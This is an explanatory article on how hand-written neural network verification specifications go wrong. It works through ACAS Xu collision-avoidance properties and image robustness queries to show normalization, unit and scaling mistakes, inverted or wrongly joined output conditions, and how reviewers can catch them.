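# Errors in hand-written neural network specifications and how reviewers can catch them

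## What does a verifier prove, and how can the proof be about the wrong thing?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a precise statement about its behaviour, and either proves the statement or finds an input for which the statement is false. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, a proof covers every input in a stated range, usually infinitely many. Engineers want such guarantees for networks in safety-critical systems such as aircraft, and since 2020 researchers have compared their verifiers at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists thirteen verifiers in the latest edition.

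A person has to write the statement that the verifier checks. This statement, called the specification, describes what the network must do in a form that a program can read. If it differs from what its author meant, a verifier with no bugs will give a correct answer to the wrong question. This mismatch is called a specification error.

### Networks, properties and the reversed question

For verification purposes, a neural network is a mathematical function. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as a graph of simple operations that turns one vector of real numbers into another. The book's smallest example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), doubles the input, adds one, and replaces any negative result with zero. Practical networks chain together many such steps, with constants set by training. When a network chooses among several options, each output is a score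 for one of them.

Albarghouthi also explains why nobody tries to prove such a network correct outright. Alan Turing could prove a factorial program correct in 1949 because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Recognising a cat has no comparable definition, which is why people train networks to do it. Verification therefore checks separate claims about desirable or undesirable behaviour. The guarantee is only as good as the list of claims, because there is no complete definition to make up for a bad list.

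Each claim is a property, and it has two parts. The precondition, P, picks out the inputs that the property covers. The postcondition, Q, is the condition that the output must meet. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the whole as

for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example, a network that imitates a car's adaptive cruise control. The network takes three inputs (the car's speed, the relative speed of the vehicle in front and the distance between the two vehicles) and outputs a suggested acceleration. The precondition restricts the inputs to ordinary driving ranges, and the postcondition requires the acceleration to stay within the limits of the production system that the network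 should copy.

No program can check infinitely many inputs one at a time, so a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The property is false if the verifier finds one, and true if it can show that none exists, because every input that satisfies P must then produce an output that satisfies Q.

The search takes two files. One contains the network, normally in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format, and the other contains the query. *Verifying a specification*, in the manual for the Vehicle specification language, defines a query as a set of equality and inequality constraints relating the network's inputs and outputs. The verifier looks for inputs that satisfy all of these constraints at once. The standard text format for queries, VNN-LIB, has no way to write "for every", so the author has to negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro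 and colleagues point out. The file then contains P together with the negation of Q.

### ACAS Xu and its first property

The oldest benchmark for neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the benchmark along with one of the first verifiers that could handle networks of that size. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a planned successor to the collision warning system that large airliners carry today. Its developers had stored the decision logic in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, large enough to be a concern in certified avionics. The table can be replaced by 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

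All 45 networks take the same five inputs. The units and ranges below come from MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*. "Ownship" is the aircraft that carries the system, and "intruder" is the other aircraft.

| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
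| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest. MathWorks calls this convention unusual, and its example multiplies the last layer by −1 so that standard software, which selects the highest score, picks the right advisory.

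Sources also list the network's outputs in different orders. Katz and colleagues list the right turns before the left ones, MathWorks lists both weak turns before both strong ones, and CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a verification platform, uses a third order. All three list clear of conflict first. For any other advisory, an author who assumed that the output vector follows one of these lists could easily constrain the wrong score.

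Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 1 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. In real units, its precondition is a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet (about ten and a half miles), an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second. Its postcondition is a clear-of-conflict score of at most 1,500.

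The Reluplex verifier proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and ran out of time on the other four. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* reports that the property was proved for all 45.

Property 1 does not guarantee that the networks recommend no turn when a slow intruder is ten miles off. A clear-of-conflict score of 1,400 satisfies it even if another advisory scores lower and the system issues that one instead. Property 2 has the same precondition and requires that clear of conflict not have the *highest* score, which would make it the worst of the five options. In the MathWorks run, 39 of the 45 networks violated property 2, although all of them satisfied property 1. The specification contains no error here, but a casual reader can still take away a much stronger guarantee than the verifier gave.

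### Reading a query

As a VNN-LIB query, with the bounds that CAISAR uses, property 1 looks like this:

```
; inputs
(assert (and (>= X0  0.6)  (<= X0  0.6798577687)))
(assert (and (>= X1 -0.5)  (<= X1  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X2 -0.5)  (<= X2  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X3  0.45) (<= X3  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X4 -0.5)  (<= X4 -0.45)))
; output
(assert (> Y0 3.9911256459))
```

A semicolon starts a comment. Each `assert` adds a constraint, and the comparison sign comes before the two values it compares, so `(>= X0 0.6)` means X0 ≥ 0.6. X0 to X4 are the five inputs in the order of the table above, and Y0 is the clear-of-conflict score. This version of the networks uses rescaled values, so 0.6 stands for 55,947.691 feet and 3.9911 for a score of 1,500.

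Five lines make up the precondition. The first limits the distance to between 55,947.691 feet and the maximum of 60,760. The next two let both angles take any value, so the intruder may be in any direction and on any heading. The X3 line limits the ownship's speed to at least 1,145 feet per second, and the X4 line limits the intruder's speed to at most 60.

The last line negates the postcondition. Property 1 requires a score of at most 1,500, so the query has a score above 1,500. The line therefore describes what the network must never do, although a reader might expect the file to list what it must do. VNN-COMP's rules specify this reading, and Ladner and colleagues describe the specifications there as "definitions of counterexamples".

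A verifier that finishes returns one of two answers. *Sat*, short for satisfiable, means that some input meets every constraint in the file, and the verifier supplies that input. *Unsat* means that no such input exists. If the query describes violations of the property, a sat answer disproves the property with a counterexample, and an unsat answer proves it. A verifier may also stop without an answer or run out of time. Some tools report results in other words. CAISAR, for example, prints "Valid" when the underlying verifier finds unsat. On property 1 for one of the networks, it printed "Valid" when using the verifier nnenum, but Marabou, another verifier, timed out after ten minutes.

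Those seven or eight lines don't mention aircraft, units, the reason for the threshold or which network they apply to. They use version 1.0 of the format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this version a name beginning with X counts as an input and a name beginning with Y as an output. Whoever starts the verifier supplies the network's ONNX file separately. MathWorks notes that two versions of the ACAS Xu networks are in circulation, one that needs rescaled data and one that takes feet and radians directly. Both have five inputs and five outputs, and nothing in the query shows which one it is for. Version 2.0, announced in December 2025 (Daggitt, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), adds explicit declarations of a network's inputs and outputs but keeps this style of assertion.

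Property 1 is also about as short as a realistic query gets. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property for a small image classifier (a slightly altered image must produce nearly the same output) takes one line in mathematical notation but a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB.

### Where a verification result can go wrong

An assessor who reads "property proved" is relying on four separate things, and any of them can fail while the rest are sound.

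The requirement may be wrong, because engineers can ask for behaviour that turns out not to be what they need. Property 2 is arguably such a case. Katz and colleagues found it false for 35 of the 36 networks they tried, but the violations were later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. After an earlier turn advisory, they may go on favouring a turn even when the intruder is far away.

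The specification may fail to express the requirement. Demarchi and colleagues, whose team includes designers of VNN-LIB, give the cruise-control limits as −3 ≤ y ≤ 1 in a formula, but as −1 to 3 in the prose a few lines later. A network could satisfy one of these properties and violate the other. A discrepancy in property 4 of ACAS Xu is harder to notice. The property covers an intruder straight ahead that is flying away more slowly than the ownship. Katz and colleagues set the intruder's speed between 700 and 800 feet per second, while the table in the MathWorks example has 0 to 400. Both ranges fit the English description equally well, so checking either against it would not reveal an error.

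A bug in the verifier may cause it to report a proof when a counterexample exists. Because of this risk, VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

Finally, the network in the aircraft may differ from the network in the file that the verifier checked. Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers run networks in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have constructed floating-point counterexamples to properties that a verifier had proved in exact arithmetic.

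Engineers have put a lot of effort into catching verifier bugs, and some of their methods are very effective. They can run the same query on several independent tools, and a disagreement exposes a fault in one of them. Some verifiers also emit a proof certificate, which a much simpler program can check. These methods don't catch specification errors. Verifiers that read the same mistaken file should all return the same answer, and a valid certificate for that answer proves only that the constraints in the file have no solution.

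### Why a false proof is worse than a false alarm

A specification error can cause a false alarm or a false proof. If the property as written requires more than its author meant, the verifier may return sat for a network that behaves well, which is a false alarm. If the property requires less, or covers different inputs, the verifier may return unsat for a network that does what the author wanted to rule out, which is a false proof.

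A false alarm comes with a counterexample that an engineer can inspect. For ACAS Xu, the counterexample is five numbers, which the engineer can convert back into feet and radians, sketch as two aircraft and run through the network. If the property was meant for distant intruders and the counterexample has one 300 feet away, anybody who looks at the sketch will suspect the precondition. Inspecting the violations of property 2 led to an explanation in the same way, although the cause was the networks' behavior and not a mistake in writing the property.

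When a verifier proves the wrong property, it outputs only "unsat", just as it would for the right one, so reviewers have no counterexample to sketch. This problem is older than neural network verification. In *Sanity checks in formal verification*, Kupferman (2006) observed that model checkers, which verify hardware and software designs, give a counterexample with a negative answer, but that most give no further information with a positive one. She reported a growing awareness that a successful run is also a reason to suspect the system or the specification. That suspicion is hard to learn because "unsat" is normally the answer everyone on the project hoped for.

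A false alarm comes with a counterexample that anyone can inspect, but it reveals the specification error only if someone does. VNN-COMP reruns every submitted counterexample through the network and checks the result against the constraints in the query, so a counterexample to a badly written property still counts as correct. A team that trusts its specification too much could even retrain a sound network to remove behavior that was never wrong.

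How likely a mistake is to end in a false proof depends on its kind. The table applies four kinds to property 1.

| Kind of mistake | Example in property 1 | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong normalization, units or scaling | a distance bound in feet, for a network that expects rescaled values | sat or unsat, but about inputs or scores that nobody meant |
| Inverted output condition | `(<= Y0 3.9911256459)` in the last line, which describes the safe case | sat for a well-behaved network; unsat only if every covered input breaks the intended property |
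| Precondition that no input meets | an ownship speed both above 0.5 and below 0.45 | unsat for every network, good or bad |
| Wrong variable or wrong bound | a limit on Y1, the score of a turn, in place of Y0 | sat or unsat, about a different claim |

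## What happens when normalization, units or scaling are wrong?

The requirement behind property 1 uses feet and feet per second, but the query gives its bounds as rescaled numbers. Somebody had to convert the original bounds, and a verifier that reads only the rescaled numbers can't check the conversion.

Networks usually train better when their inputs are of similar size, so engineers shift and scale the raw values first. This step is called normalization. For ACAS Xu the formula is

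normalized value = (real value − mean) / range

and the way back is real value = normalized value × range + mean. Feet and radians belong to what is called problem space, and the converted numbers to network space. Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the two the embedding gap, and they split a proof about a real system into steps. The verifier does the first step, showing that the network has a certain property in network space. A further step must show that any network with that property, once somebody wraps it in its conversions, also behaves as intended in problem space. When an author converts the bounds by hand, usually nobody proves that further step, and a scaling mistake breaks it.

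### Property 1, converted by hand

MathWorks and *Examples*, a page in the manual for DNNV, another verification toolkit, list the same constants for all five inputs. MathWorks rounds the output constants to 7.52 and 373.95, while *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives more digits.

| Quantity | Real value | Mean | Range | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance | 55,947.691 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 0.6 |
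| ownship speed | 1,145 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | 0.45 |
| intruder speed | 60 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | −0.45 |
| clear-of-conflict score | 1,500 | 7.518884 | 373.94992 | 3.9911256 |

For the distance, subtracting the mean of 19,791.091 from 55,947.691 gives 36,156.6, and dividing that by the range of 60,261 gives exactly 0.6. Both angles have a mean of 0 and a range of 2π, so −π to π becomes −0.5 to 0.5. These results match the bounds in CAISAR's version of the query.

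They also explain the odd distance in the requirement, 55,947.691 feet, which normalizes to 0.6. The author probably chose that round number in network space and converted it to feet afterwards, so a reviewer is unlikely to find an operational reason for the figure.

### A score threshold that nothing can exceed

If the author converts the inputs but forgets the output, the last line of the query reads `(assert (> Y0 1500))`, and the verifier searches for a normalized score above 1,500. The corresponding unnormalized score is 1,500 × 373.94992 + 7.518884, or about 561,000. A network could give clear-of-conflict a score of 100,000, more than sixty times the intended limit, and still pass.

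The verifier's result does not reveal the mistake. MathWorks proved the correct property for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, and a score that never exceeds 1,500 never exceeds 561,000 either. The correct and mistaken queries should therefore both return unsat on every one of these networks, and their results could differ only on a network that violates property 1.

A threshold of 1,500 is correct for networks that return scores in real units. MathWorks uses such networks in its own check of property 1, where the threshold appears as −1,500 because the signs are flipped. With the rescaled networks from VNN-COMP, meeting the same threshold guarantees almost nothing. The opposite mistake is to use the rescaled threshold, 3.9911, with a network that returns real scores. A sound network will probably exceed it for some input, causing a false alarm.

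Some normalization errors hardly matter. An author who divides by the range but forgets to subtract the mean gets 4.0112, which stands for a real score of 1,507.5. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties only compare scores with each other, so a badly scaled output can't affect them. All five scores share one mean and one range, so normalization never changes which is lowest. DNNV's code for property 3, for instance, correctly normalizes the input bounds and leaves the outputs alone.

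### Distances that nobody meant

Several plausible slips in converting the precondition change the distances that property 1 covers.

| Slip | Distances covered |
|---|---|
| none | 55,948 to 60,760 ft |
| both bounds left in feet, for a network that expects normalized values | 3.37 to 3.66 billion ft |
| mean not subtracted | 75,739 to 80,551 ft |
| constants guessed from the input's limits | 45,149 to 49,922 ft |
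| bounds in meters, converted as if they were feet | 17,053 to 18,520 ft |
| normalized bounds, for a network that expects feet | 0.60 to 0.68 ft |

In every row except the first, the region has moved so far that it contains none of the intended distances. A proof would therefore cover none of the inputs the author had in mind.

The second row puts the intruder more than twice as far away as the Moon. These networks consist of linear steps and steps that replace negative numbers with zero, so far outside the training data each score continues along a straight line. Whether the verifier returns sat or unsat then depends on which way the line slopes. Anyone who converted a counterexample back to feet would see that the distance was absurd, but an unsat result would give no sign of the error. If the author leaves only the lower bound in feet, no input can satisfy both bounds, so the query is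 unsat for every network.

Guessed constants are harder to spot. For both speeds, the mean is the midpoint of the permitted interval and the range is its width, so an author might assume the same for distance and use 30,380 and 60,760. The real constants are 19,791.091 and 60,261. The guessed constants give bounds of 0.42 and 0.5, well within the limits that MathWorks gives for normalized distances, −0.3284 to 0.6799. The bounds in meters also stay within those limits, so a range check would miss both errors, though it would catch those in the second and third rows.

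The last row describes an intruder seven or eight inches away. The other bounds are also unrealistic, with the ownship moving at half a foot per second and the intruder at a negative speed. Clear of conflict ought to have a bad score at such a distance, so a sound network would probably produce a counterexample. But an engineer who still believes that the network takes normalized values will convert that counterexample with the usual formula. A distance of 0.63 feet then becomes 57,756 feet, and the false alarm looks like a real fault in how the network handles an ordinary encounter with a slow, distant aircraft.

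### Degrees and radians

Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. "Straight ahead" means an angle θ between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees to either side. Dividing 0.06 by 2π gives 0.00955, the bound in the query.

An author who mistakes 0.06 radians for degrees divides by 360 instead of 2π and gets 0.000167, which makes the region 57 times narrower. At these distances, the correct bound lets the intruder be about 90 to 108 feet to the side of the ownship's course, while the mistaken bound allows less than two feet. A network that fails whenever the intruder is one degree off center would violate the intended property but could still satisfy the mistaken one. An unsat result would not reveal the error, because properties are easier to prove over a smaller region.

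The same mistake affects the other angle differently. Property 3 requires ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, to be at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly the opposite direction. Read as degrees, 3.10 means that the two aircraft fly in nearly the same direction. This moves the region, so a property about head-on encounters becomes one about an intruder flying ahead on almost the same course. If the intruder is faster, it is pulling away and "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. A good network could therefore fail the property, and the heading in the verifier's counterexample could reveal the mistake.

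An error can also make the region too large. If the author doesn't convert 0.06 at all, the query covers 21.6 degrees to either side. An unsat result would then cover a wider range of θ than the property requires. A sat result might only mean that the network fails at an angle outside the intended range, such as 15 degrees.

### A perturbation of the wrong size

A robustness property for images requires the label to stay the same when every pixel changes by up to a number ε. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and most image pipelines first divide them by 255. A common choice of ε is 8/255, or eight steps of brightness.

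Normalization then subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, which plays the part of the range. The mean cancels out of the difference between two pixels:

(p + ε − mean) / std − (p − mean) / std = ε / std

When normalization divides pixel values by the standard deviation, ε has to be divided by it too. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the original image becomes a change of 32/255 in the normalized values. An author who applies 8/255 directly to the normalized values covers changes of only 2/255 in the original image.

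Ladner and colleagues report results for one network architecture, trained separately for each perturbation radius, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. The verifier could prove robustness for 66% of the test images at a radius of 2/255 and for 35% at 8/255. A team that mislabeled 2/255 as 8/255 would report a far more robust network than it had.

Other mistakes change the image as well as the radius. The table shows the real pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the network's input corresponds to. It assumes a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.25 unless a row lists another value, and an intended ε of 8/255.

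| Mistake | Black becomes | White becomes | Radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 8/255 |
| ε not divided by 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 2/255 |
| normalization left out | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/255 |
| normalization done twice | −2 | 2 | 32/255 |
| division by 0.2 where training used 0.25 | −0.125 | 1.125 | 10/255 |
| division by 0.25 where training used 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.4/255 |
| pixels from 0 to 1 where the file expects 0 to 255 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.03/255 |
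| pixels from 0 to 255 where the file expects 0 to 1 | 0 | 255 | 2,040/255 |

Failing to divide ε by the standard deviation is the hardest of these mistakes to notice because it doesn't affect the image itself. The network still classifies the unperturbed image correctly, but the region around it is too small.

If a preprocessing error changes the image, the network may mislabel it even without a perturbation. The unperturbed image is then a counterexample, and the verifier can return sat almost immediately. If nearly every image in a batch fails this way, there is good reason to suspect the preprocessing. But preprocessing errors don't always cause such failures. Omitting normalization leaves a pale gray image that some networks will still recognize, and the verifier may then prove robustness at a quarter of the intended radius.

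In the second-to-last row, every picture becomes practically black, so the network should give nearly the same answer to all of them. Images whose label matches that answer are reported as robust, and the rest fail. A reviewer who saw the whole batch might notice the pattern, but a single proof would look fine.

### Where the wrong constants come from

Each channel of a color image has its own normalization constants. *Always-Sparse Training by Growing Connections with Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2024) lists standard deviations of 0.247, 0.243 and 0.262 for red, green and blue in CIFAR-10. An ε of 8/255 therefore becomes 0.127, 0.129 and 0.120 after normalization. Using 0.127 for all three does little harm, because the radius only changes to about 8.5/255 in blue and 7.9/255 in green.

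A second set of constants for the same photographs can cause a larger error. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses practically the same means but standard deviations of 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010. Either set is correct for a network trained with it. If an author uses the larger standard deviations for a network trained with the smaller ones, an intended radius of 8/255 shrinks to between 6.1/255 and 6.6/255, and the picture loses about a fifth of its contrast. The reverse mistake increases the radius to around 10/255 and gives white pixels values above white. In both cases the image stays recognizable, so the network will probably label it correctly and the verdict won't reveal the mistake.

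The correct normalization constants can depend on the tool and the model as well as the dataset. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) compared several tools and found that the same model on the same dataset may need different normalization in different tools. Two models for the same dataset in Keras also needed different normalization.

Pixel scale can also cause confusion. In VNN-COMP 2026, the traffic-sign benchmark sets ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, while the benchmarks on ordinary photographs that state a radius use 1/255 to 8/255. The traffic-sign values only make sense for pixels from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 1 would let any picture turn into any other, and the verifier would almost certainly find a counterexample. It is worse to use an ε of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 255, where it is three hundredths of one brightness step, so the region contains no real image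 except the original. A proof of robustness there gives no more information than running the network once. The CIFAR-10 benchmark from the Marabou team in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) has bounds of 0.012 and 0.024, about three and six brightness steps, and its description states that the networks expect values between 0 and 1, which a reader needs to know to interpret the bounds.

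Channel order can also be wrong, because some software stores colors in the order red, green, blue and some in the reverse order. In *Ordering of RGB is wrong in ncs-fullcheck.c*, a thread on Intel's forum, a user reported that sample code subtracted the means without first reversing the channels. Someone replied to confirm the fault and promised a fix in the next release. With the CIFAR-10 constants, swapping red and blue changes the radius by only about 6%. If the pixel values are swapped as well, the region moves to a different picture, in which an orange object is blue. A network that relies on color will often mislabel that picture, which reveals the mistake, but a network that relies on shape may still label it correctly.

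Constants unrelated to ε also need converting. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a test that shifts images sideways and fills the empty border with zeros. The authors meant the border to be black, but their images were normalized to between −1 and 1, where zero is mid-gray and black is −1. They note in an appendix that this slightly biases the test, and give the corrected code.

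Limits on valid pixel values carry the same risk. The example robustness specifications in Cordeiro and colleagues' paper require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. If an author copies that limit into a query on normalized CIFAR-10 images, the query allows only red values between 0.49 and 0.74 of full brightness, and no input satisfies it when the image has a black pixel.

### Normalization inside or outside the model file

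An author should normalize inputs only if the ONNX file doesn't already do so. Some files contain only the trained network and take normalized values, while others start with the normalization step and take raw values. If the author assumes the wrong kind, the query normalizes the inputs twice or not at all.

Alberti and colleagues point out that software commonly normalizes inputs at run time, outside the network, and that VNN-LIB has no place to record it. The ONNX file doesn't always help. Normalization can appear there as a visible subtraction and division, but it can also disappear into the first layer. If that layer computes W·z + b from a normalized input z, then

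W·(x − mean)/range + b = (W/range)·x + (b − W·mean/range)

so a layer with different weights does the same job on the raw input x. Nothing in the shape of the network reveals the change. MathWorks describes the two circulating versions of the ACAS Xu networks as having the same architecture, so counting layers won't tell an assessor which one is on the desk.

Most documented cases of this confusion come from people who run networks rather than verify them. In *Accuracy mismatch on export ONNX* (2020), a user of the fastai library could not reproduce a model's accuracy after exporting it. The export did not include the library's preprocessing, and the user had wrongly assumed that training used the normalization constants for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. In *Stream* (2024), a log of messages about the Wasmtime software project, a developer lists the normalization that an ONNX model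 requires and is "not sure if we missed input data preprocessing" or whether it happened elsewhere.

Two threads about Hailo chips show that the normalization constants depend on whether normalization happens inside the model or beforehand. *How to include Normalize (mean/std) preprocessing during ONNX to HEF conversion?* advises building normalization into the model by multiplying the usual ImageNet constants by 255, so that a mean of 0.485 becomes 123.675, and not normalizing the data beforehand. In *How does normalization differ from pytorch normalization?*, a user supplied pixels between 0 and 1 to a model with such a built-in layer, and the toolchain warned that it expected values from 0 to 255. It could detect the mismatch because it took the layer into account and checked the range of the data. A verifier that receives only bounds and a network has no expected range to check the bounds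 against.

Public examples of the same mistake in a verification query are much rarer, but that is only weak evidence that it seldom happens. People who run a network notice bad preprocessing because the accuracy drops, as the fastai user did. A verification run doesn't report accuracy, and the verifier gives no warning when it returns unsat for the wrong region.

CAISAR's developers saw that the two sets of numbers could confuse readers. Their tutorial states property 1 in feet and then writes 0.6 in the code. A revision on the Frama-C code server adds a note attributing "the diverging values from the specification" to an extra normalization step. In a later change, *Contextualized warning in ACAS-Xu*, the developers promise built-in normalization functions for a future release. Alberti and colleagues have since let authors write the normalization into the specification, and Daggitt, Kokke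 and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, address the same gap with their own language. In a plain VNN-LIB query, the author still has to convert the values, and a reviewer who wants to check the conversion has to get the constants from another source.

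## What happens when the output condition is written backwards?

The output condition can be backwards even when every number in the query is right, because its author has to negate the postcondition by hand.

The obvious way to negate a requirement would be to put "not" in front of it, but the grammar that Roy and colleagues define has only "and", "or" and six comparison signs. The author has to work the negation inward until it reaches the individual comparisons:

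| In the requirement | In the query |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a > b |
| a < b | a ≥ b |
| a = b | a ≠ b |
| A and B | (not A) or (not B) |
| A or B | (not A) and (not B) |

For property 1 this means changing one sign, but other ACAS Xu properties take more work. In the table below, the lowest score determines the advisory, as it does in the original networks.

| Property | Requirement | What the query must describe |
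|---|---|---|
| 3 | clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | clear of conflict ≤ each of the other four ("and") |
| 6 | clear of conflict has the lowest score | at least one of the other four < clear of conflict ("or") |
| 7 | neither strong turn has the lowest score | strong left ≤ all the others, or strong right ≤ all the others |
| 8 | clear of conflict or weak left has the lowest score | at least one of the other three < both of them |

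Property 8 shows how much the query can differ from the English. Applied literally, the rules give "some advisory scores below clear of conflict, and some advisory scores below weak left", where each "some" stands for a list of alternatives joined by "or". The VNN-COMP specifications that Ladner and colleagues describe have the opposite structure, a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which may contain several conditions joined by "and". The specification's author therefore has to rearrange the formula, and a reviewer has to check the result. The rearrangement is correct here because, if neither of the two permitted advisories has the lowest score, one of the other three must score below both.

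Verification tools can contain this error too. CAISAR's connection to the Marabou verifier once passed on the goal without negating it. Bobot, in *[Marabou] Negate the goal*, added a function that turns "or" into "and" and reverses the comparisons. The function rejects any goal that contains "and", because CAISAR first splits such a goal into separate queries. For property 6 that means four queries, one for each rival advisory, and the property holds only if all four are unsat. The change was a development fix and doesn't show that anyone relied on a false proof.

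### Asserting the requirement itself

The simplest mistake is to forget the negation. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two outputs, y0 = x and y1 = 2 − x. The requirement is that y0 exceeds y1, and the author writes exactly that:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (> Y0 Y1))
```

y0 exceeds y1 only if x is greater than 2 − x, which means x must be greater than 1. No permitted input is greater than 1, so the verifier returns unsat, which reads as "property proved". Yet the requirement is false for every input. At x = 0.5, for example, y0 is 0.5 and y1 is 1.5. With the correct last line, `(assert (<= Y0 Y1))`, every number from 0 to 1 is a counterexample.

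With a backwards query, the verifier returns unsat only if the network violates the requirement on every covered input. It returns sat for a network that always meets the requirement, and also for one that fails on half the region. In the second case the verdict is right by accident, but the verifier supplies an input on which the network meets the requirement.

A network can plausibly fail on every input a precondition allows, because many preconditions cover a small region in which the network gives the same answer throughout. If a classifier mislabels a photograph, it will often mislabel every slightly altered copy in the same way. Given a backwards robustness query, a verifier would then report the photograph as robust. For an accurate classifier, a batch of these queries would yield only a few "proofs", all for images that the network gets wrong.

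ACAS Xu could produce a similar pattern. MathWorks verified property 3, which forbids clear of conflict when an intruder is approaching from straight ahead, for 42 of the 45 networks. The three that violated it cover encounters in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away. A backwards query would return sat for all 42 networks that satisfy the property. If the other three advise clear of conflict throughout the region, the query would appear to prove the property for them.

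A team would probably investigate 42 unexpected failures. Running any of the supposed counterexamples through its network would show an intruder directly ahead and an advisory to turn, which is what the property requires. A team that checked only one of the three bad networks would not see these failures.

Documentation can encourage this mistake. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the NNV verifier, says the output constraints in a VNN-LIB file define "the safety property". It explains `y1 <= y2` as meaning that the first advisory's score "must not exceed" the second's. Under VNN-COMP's rules, the constraint would describe a violation. For example, the query for Property 3 contains the line `(<= Y0 Y1)`. If that line were a safety requirement, clear of conflict would have to score at least as well as weak left, but the property is meant to stop the network from choosing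 clear of conflict. The tutorial states the property itself correctly, and its wording is not evidence of a wrong result. But an author who followed the explanation when writing a new file would leave out the negation.

### "And" in place of "or"

An author can reverse every comparison correctly and still join them with the wrong word. For example, a second network on the same interval has outputs y0 = 1, y1 = 2x − 0.2 and y2 = 1.8 − 2x, and y0 must be the highest.

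| x | y0 | y1 | y2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | y2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | y0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | y1 |

There are two ways to violate the requirement: y1 can reach y0, or y2 can. It is natural to give each its own line:

```
(assert (>= Y1 Y0))
(assert (>= Y2 Y0))
```

Separate assertions are joined by an implicit "and", so the verifier looks for an input where both rival outputs are at least y0. The first is at least y0 only when x is at least 0.6, and the second only when x is at most 0.4, so the verifier returns unsat even though a rival matches or beats y0 on 80% of the interval. The correct version is a single assertion, `(assert (or (>= Y1 Y0) (>= Y2 Y0)))`, which returns sat.

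The mistaken query still proves that y0 always beats at least one other output, so it never comes last. With only two outputs, never coming last is the same as always coming first, apart from ties, so a test on a two-output network would not expose the error. The difference grows with the number of outputs. For a classifier with ten classes, the mistake reduces "the correct label always wins" to "the correct label never comes tenth". Most trained networks would probably pass, even with large changes to the image. A reviewer might become suspicious if nearly every image were certified at a large radius, but a single result would look normal.

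Property 7 forbids both strong turns, and MathWorks found that the network violates it. The property is violated when either strong left or strong right has the lowest score. If an author joined these two cases with "and" instead of "or", the verifier would report a violation only if it found an input where the two tie for the lowest score. Unless the region contains such a tie, the verifier would report the property as proved despite the known violation.

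The opposite slip, writing "or" where the query needs "and", tends to cause false alarms. In property 3, the verifier would return sat if clear of conflict scored no higher than at least one other advisory. A network that ranked strong left first and clear of conflict second would fail, even though it advised a turn. Anyone can catch this mistake by checking which advisory the network chose in the counterexample.

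### Lowest score or highest score

Scores in the ACAS Xu networks work like costs, so the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) later introduced two open systems inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. Their scores estimate future reward, so the advisory with the highest score is chosen. HorizontalCAS has the same five advisories as ACAS Xu, so it is easy to assume that its scores work the same way.

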